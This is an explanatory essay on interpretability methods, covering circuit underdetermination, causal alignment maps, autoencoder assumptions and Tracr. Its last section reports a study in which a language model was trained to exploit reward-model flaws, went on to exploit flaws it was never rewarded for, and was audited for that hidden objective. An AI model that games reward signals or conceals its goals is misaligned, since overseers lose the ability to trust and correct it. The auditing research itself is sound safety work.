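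These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in slightly different groups of neurons. Anatomists would not have treated a drawing that left out one collateral as a separate theory of the brain. A part that works alone also may not be the part that matters in the whole network. But the two algorithms do conflict, because they describe different intermediate steps and the standard test accepted both.

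The problem grew with network size. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training a network on more logical tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number of readings, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. Large language models learn far more tasks than that, so nobody can safely extrapolate to them from these tiny networks in either direction. The underdetermination will prove temporary only if a stricter test can rule out most of the readings.

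One such test is causal. Sutter and colleagues studied it with sentences in which two people find something and one of them gives it away. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right next word is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this keeps one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The test for whether a network uses that algorithm has four steps:

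1. The researcher runs the network on two sentences and saves the activation vectors from one layer.
2. An alignment map converts each vector into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the inner variable.
3. The researcher copies those coordinates from one sentence to the other, converts the result back and lets the network finish.
4. If the network now gives the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap, the trial counts as a success.

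Most researchers use linear maps that only rotate or reflect the vectors. When Sutter and colleagues allowed complicated nonlinear maps, the test succeeded in every trial on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map aligns the two.

A network's activity usually retains its whole input, even if the weights are random, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the activity, compute the answer and write back a vector that makes the network produce it. The map then performs the algorithm that the researcher believes the network is using. The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data, but the experiments found good ones for real language models.

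Linear maps behaved much better. They came close to perfect alignment only in a fully trained model, and their success rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. This is some of the best evidence for the linear picture, since a linear map could have failed on the trained model and didn't. It also counts against the idea that the tools simply return what their users expect, because a tool can produce results they don't expect unless it is flexible enough to fit everything.

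But researchers who use only linear maps may miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

### How far the comparison with Golgi and Cajal goes

Unlike Golgi and Cajal, interpretability researchers can record every unit of a network, repeat a run exactly, and change a single number to see what happens.

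However, complete records don't supply an explanation. He and colleagues point to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all its neurons and their connections but can't explain its behavior from the map. A researcher studying an artificial network starts with a similar map and still has to decide what the network's parts are.

The tools for deciding this have different built-in assumptions:

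| Tool | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest. | A feature mixes a concept with its neighbors. |
| TopK autoencoder | Concepts differ in angle and need equally many features. | It describes complicated concepts poorly. |
| SpaDE | Distance separates concepts. | It splits one concept into several narrow ones. |
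| Linear alignment map | Each variable occupies a flat subspace. | It overlooks variables stored nonlinearly. |
| Complicated nonlinear map | Almost nothing. | It finds algorithms that the network doesn't use. |

ReLU autoencoders, linear probes and linear alignment maps are all methods for finding flat structure. Agreement among them is good evidence that a result is not an artifact of any one method. It is weaker evidence that the network has no curved structure, just as Cajal's stains could all show separate neurons without revealing very thin bridges between them.

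The comparison does not hold for what the two sides disagree about. Anatomists on both sides accepted that a cell has a surface, so electron microscopy could settle their dispute by showing a complete membrane between two nerve cells. A feature has no physical boundary of this kind. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, seven landmarks and one angle may both describe it correctly, so there may be nothing more for a better instrument to find.

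An experiment could still show which description is more useful. If the days form an evenly spaced circle, one rotation of about 51 degrees should turn Monday into Tuesday, Tuesday into Wednesday and so on through the week. If they are seven unrelated directions, there is no reason to expect a single rotation in one plane to do this. If the rotation worked, the angle would capture the order of the days, which a list of seven features leaves out. This test would be closer than another autoencoder to what the electron microscope did for the neuron doctrine, because the two descriptions predict different results.

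### Models with a known answer

Researchers can also build a network whose structure they already know and see whether a tool finds it. Training a network on a known task isn't enough, because Méloux and colleagues knew that their network computed XOR but not how. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a program that builds such networks by turning a short set of written instructions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

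Such a network serves the same purpose as the lettered metal grid that microscopists used to test their instruments. A tool has a serious fault if it can't recover the written instructions. Even if it recovers them, it may still fail on an ordinary network, because training produces networks that are much less tidy.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary conditions in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model documents describing supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that this training had never rewarded. It was therefore reasonable to describe the model as pursuing high scores in general, rather than just having learned separate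 habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. Three of them identified the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to get the model to reveal it. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not identify the objective.

This is more persuasive than a high labeling score, because the teams could have been wrong and someone knew the right answer. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's weights, and the data included documents that plainly described the flaws, so their success doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed. Searches and feature labels might reveal far less about a goal that emerged gradually in training and that no document described.

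All four teams also examined the same model, which did have a hidden objective, so the exercise can't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that had none. Adding some models with no planted objective would provide a control for the auditors as well as for their tools.
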